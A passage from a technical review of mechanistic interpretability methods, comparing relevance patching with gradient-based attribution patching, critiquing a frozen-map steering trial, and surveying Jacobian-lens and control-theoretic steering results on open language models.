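| Pythia 70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
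| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimate has a correlation of only 0.006, while RelP reaches 0.956. RelP is better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. Its advantage for attention outputs is usually small, at most 0.032 outside GPT-2 Large and Qwen2 7B.

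In all three families with more than one model, RelP's correlation for the residual stream also falls as the model gets larger. Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, has RelP's lowest correlation for every kind of component. A correlation of 0.549 means the estimates account for only about 30% of the variation in the true effects.

### Why constant gates can beat the gradient

The gradient suits tiny changes, but patching usually makes large ones. Jafari and colleagues cite an analysis by Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching in 2022. He blamed the method's failures in the residual stream on the size of the activations there and the nonlinearity of LayerNorm.

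Freezing the RMSNorm denominator can give a more accurate prediction of a patch's effect than the tangent does. For example, suppose a patch replaces the vector (3, 4) with (5, 0) just before RMSNorm. Both vectors have a root mean square of 3.536, so the frozen denominator is still correct and the frozen operation returns the true output, (1.414, 0). The tangent at (3, 4) predicts (1.754, 0.453) instead, because the derivative of RMSNorm discards the part of the change that lies along the original vector.

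Freezing a normalization factor is exact for any swap between vectors of equal size, however different their directions. Two prompts made of the same words probably produce activations of similar size, which would explain much of RelP's success. This is an inference, since Jafari and colleagues did not measure the sizes. They also did not freeze the normalization factors and the activation multipliers separately, so their results don't show which matters more.

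### What the correlations leave open

Jafari and colleagues describe freezing the attention weights as one of the rules for transformers, but they did not apply it to any of the eight models. Instead, they backpropagated through the softmax as usual. The results therefore support freezing two of the three kinds of gate in Golden's map and do not test the third.

The third kind matters most when a patch changes which tokens a head attends to. When the query in the bank-balance lookup switches from Ann to Ben, RelP as tested would give the same prediction as the ordinary gradient. That prediction has the right sign but is far too small.

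Qwen2 and Gemma 2 also have multiplicative gates in their MLP blocks, where RelP uses the half-rule instead of pure freezing. Golden's row for the SwiGLU unit correctly predicts the effect of changing the second coordinate, while the half-rule predicts only half of it. A Pearson correlation doesn't reveal this kind of error when it is uniform, because a method that halved every effect would still have a correlation of 1. A high correlation shows that RelP is good at finding the components that matter, but not that it gets the size of their effects right.

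Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real patches on only one task. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, they used RelP to select sparse autoencoder features in Pythia 70M. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. RelP selected features about as well as integrated gradients, which needed ten steps per estimate. This supports using RelP to choose a set of components, but it doesn't check the estimated effect of each one.

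Independent use of RelP has given less settled results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied RelP and patching with integrated gradients to six tasks in five models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B. The two methods' scores for attention heads and MLP blocks on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The sets of components they selected as important for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either set). By comparison, the sets that integrated gradients selected for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

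RelP's selections were somewhat more task-specific than those of integrated gradients. Disabling the components RelP selected for a task lowered accuracy on that task by 5.4 percentage points more than disabling the components it selected for other tasks. For integrated gradients, the difference was 0.7 points. But a disagreement between two estimates doesn't show which is closer to the effects of real patches.

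*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) measures how the gradient estimate fails, which matters for RelP because RelP still uses the ordinary derivative of attention. The paper adds a second-order term to the estimate, based on how the gradient changes along the patch. Its theory predicts the largest errors where this term dominates, with Pythia 410M on indirect object identification as a bad case and GPT-2 on the same task as a good one. Jafari and colleagues' figures for attention outputs fit that prediction, at 0.879 for Pythia 410M and 0.979 for GPT-2 Small.

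*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested gradient estimates of patching effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimates correlated at 0.946 with the effects of real patching. In π0.5, the estimated effect of changes involving direction was the largest positive effect of any type of change, but their effect under real patching was negative. It is unclear whether RelP would correct such errors. Jafari and colleagues did not compare RelP with AtP*, a more reliable form of attribution patching that Kramár and colleagues published in 2024.

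### Golden's steering trial

RelP predicts the effects of changes from a partly frozen map. Golden used complete frozen maps on new prompts, but for a different purpose. He computed the map for "The Golden Gate", which the models continue with "Bridge", from the embeddings to a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. He then applied this map to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt and blended the result into the same layer:

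steered activation = λ · f(x_new) + (1 − λ) · M(x_steer) · x_new

Here f(x_new) is the layer's normal activation for the new prompt, M(x_steer) is the frozen map from "The Golden Gate", and λ sets the balance between them. The remaining layers then run as usual.

Golden published three examples, which he calls pilot results:

- **Qwen 3 8B** continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, and added that it is one of the most famous bridges in the world.
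- **Llama 3.1 8B**, given a sentence about a trip to Arizona, planned to hike the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge" in the Grand Canyon.
- **Gemma 3 12B**, given a sentence about a trip to New York, described a Broadway show called "The Golden Gate Bridge Bridge".

He concludes from the success of this steering that the frozen map captures "actual semantic representations". However, the trial doesn't show that the map predicts what the model does with other inputs. If it did, M(x_steer) · x_new would equal f(x_new), and blending the two would change nothing. The steering works only because the map gives the wrong activation for the new prompt, and the error happens to push the model towards the bridge.

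A much simpler matrix might work equally well. The rank-one matrix that exists for any function turns every new prompt into a multiple of the activation for "The Golden Gate". Adding that multiple to a layer is close to ordinary activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector for a concept. Golden's map may work in much the same way, since he finds that the maps from the embeddings to later layers have a low stable rank.

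Golden compares each steered response only with the model's normal one. The most informative missing baseline is adding the activation for "The Golden Gate" directly, at the same strength. A frozen map from a phrase unrelated to bridges would show whether the effect depends on the phrase. The trial also needs many more prompts and a success rate, because three chosen examples can't show how often the method fails.

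### One matrix for many prompts

Researchers who want a linear map to work on new inputs usually give up exactness and start from ordinary Jacobians. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) computed how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer. They averaged this Jacobian over 1,000 prompts, all starting positions, and all positions at or after each starting position. This gives one matrix per layer, which they call the Jacobian lens.

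Multiplying an activation by the matrix and passing the result through the final normalization and the unembedding ranks the tokens that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the middle layers gave "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In roughly the first third of the layers, the rankings are mostly noise.

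Gurnee and colleagues therefore judge the lens by whether its words make sense in context and whether editing activations along its directions changes the model's behaviour accordingly, rather than by how well it reconstructs the final layer. Suppressing these directions leaves the model's writing fluent but impairs its more complex reasoning.

The averaged matrix can predict the output very poorly. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, fitted one to Qwen3.6 27B with 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Across 39 layers, its top token matched the model's in only 2% of cases. But it still preserved some specific content. When they applied it to an activation from a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, "Italy" was among the top tokens, although the riddle never names the country.

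Wang and Reid's results for Ouro, a model that runs its whole stack of layers four times, show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether the predicted activations preserve a concept. The matrix from one pass to the next gave activations with a cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.45 to the real ones, higher than the 0.19 in Qwen, but lost "Italy" entirely. They attribute this loss to the end of each pass, where training makes the activation readable as a token before the next pass re-encodes it.

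### What survives the averaging

If a direction raises an output by 2 in one prompt and lowers it by 2 in another, the average effect is zero, which is wrong for both. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues develop this point in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. In four open language models, they found that the singular values of the average Jacobian looked quite different from those of the individual Jacobians.

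They also derived which directions the average favours. The average matrix amplifies an input direction v by the product of three numbers:

gain(v) = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, a, is the average size of the effect in individual cases. The other two, ρ_τ and ρ_c, are coherences between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high when the effect is similar at different distances along the text, and ρ_c is high when it is similar in different contexts. For example, a direction with an average effect of 2 and coherences of 0.8 and 0.5 has a gain of 0.8. The lens ranks it below a direction with an average effect of 1 and coherences of 1, which has a gain of 1.

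The topic of a document is likely to score well, because it affects many later words in a similar way. The type of the current word also matters, but its influence varies by position and tends to cancel out. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" would lower the coherence across contexts by changing how the model treats other information. The gain also has no fixed relation to the share of activation variance a direction explains, which can be almost all or almost none for a favoured direction.

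*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of the average Jacobian, showing that it is exactly the linear map with the smallest mean squared error if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution. For example, the derivative of x³ is 3x², which averages 3 when x has a standard Gaussian distribution, and the best-fitting line also has slope 3. If x is instead always −1 or 1, the average derivative is still 3, but the best-fitting line has slope 1.

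Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries much larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include the error from this non-Gaussianity in their analysis and find that, in Qwen3 8B, both this error and the error from the model's curvature shrink as the starting layer gets closer to the output. They also find that a small share of position pairs contributes most of the Jacobians' squared size. Keeping only the top 10–20% of positions made the lens better at recovering the right intermediate concepts.

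### Steering with Jacobians from other prompts

Jacobians from one set of prompts can also help control a model on another set. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) used the linear quadratic regulator, which engineers also combine with exact factorizations. They computed each layer's ordinary Jacobian once, at the average activation for prompts with the desired property, such as being harmless. They used these matrices to calculate how strongly to correct each layer, and reused the result for every new prompt.

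Using a frozen map on other prompts relies on the layer's Jacobian being similar across those prompts. Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and scored how closely their dominant output directions matched, with 1 being a perfect match. For arbitrary prompts, scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, scores in the middle layers were around 0.5.

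The score uses only the left singular vectors and the singular values, so two rank-one matrices that write to the same output direction get a perfect score even if they respond to completely different inputs. The score also measures similarity one layer at a time, and small differences can build up across many layers.

The steering results are a more practical test. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations and a truthfulness score, which is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. "Feedback only" is a simpler controller that Skifstad and colleagues built with the same targets but no Jacobians.

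| Model | Toxic: unsteered | Toxic: feedback only | Toxic: with Jacobians | Truthful: unsteered | Truthful: feedback only | Truthful: with Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 48.6 | 58.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 53.2 | 61.5 | 76.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 55.3 | 78.5 | 84.7 |

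The Jacobians improved on feedback alone in every case, though the differences for toxicity in Qwen 2.5 32B and truthfulness in Llama 3 8B are within the margin of error. The intervention that improved truthfulness also lowered Qwen 2.5 32B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 82.8% to 75.4%.

These results do not require accurate predictions over many layers. The controller measures and corrects the actual activation at every layer, so an error at one layer doesn't have to persist. A frozen map used to predict the model's output on a changed prompt gets no such corrections.

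### When a map carries over to a new input

The algebra implies that a frozen map should predict well when an intervention or new input barely changes the gates, and RelP's results are consistent with this. But no experiment described here compared how much the gates changed with the size of the prediction error. To test whether RelP succeeds because the activations are similar in size, one could check whether its worst estimates come from the patches that change the normalization factors most.

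The effect also has to reach the output without changing attention patterns. Direct evidence on this is mixed. In Kamath and colleagues' banana experiment, changing the attention patterns of certain heads was enough to change the answer. But Gurnee and colleagues recomputed the Jacobian lens with attention patterns frozen and report that their qualitative results stayed the same. Much of what the lens captures therefore seems not to depend on changes in attention, perhaps because effects that do depend on them vary more between contexts and cancel in the average.

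One map can work for many prompts only if the model also processes the relevant directions similarly in all of them. Researchers have measured this for ordinary Jacobians, through the similarity scores for Gemma 2 2B and the persistence of "Italy" across 39 layers of Qwen3.6 27B. It is unknown whether frozen maps from different prompts agree as closely. Frozen maps omit the gates' derivatives, which might make them more alike, but they still include the gate values, which change with every prompt.

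None of these experiments tests whether a complete frozen map predicts what the model will do if one word of the prompt changes, which is the question that matters most for Golden's method. One could compute the map for a prompt, replace a word, and compare the map's prediction with the model's output. The tangent and a prediction of no change would serve as baselines. Repeating the test with the attention weights updated to their new values, and all other gates still frozen, would show how much of the error comes from freezing attention.
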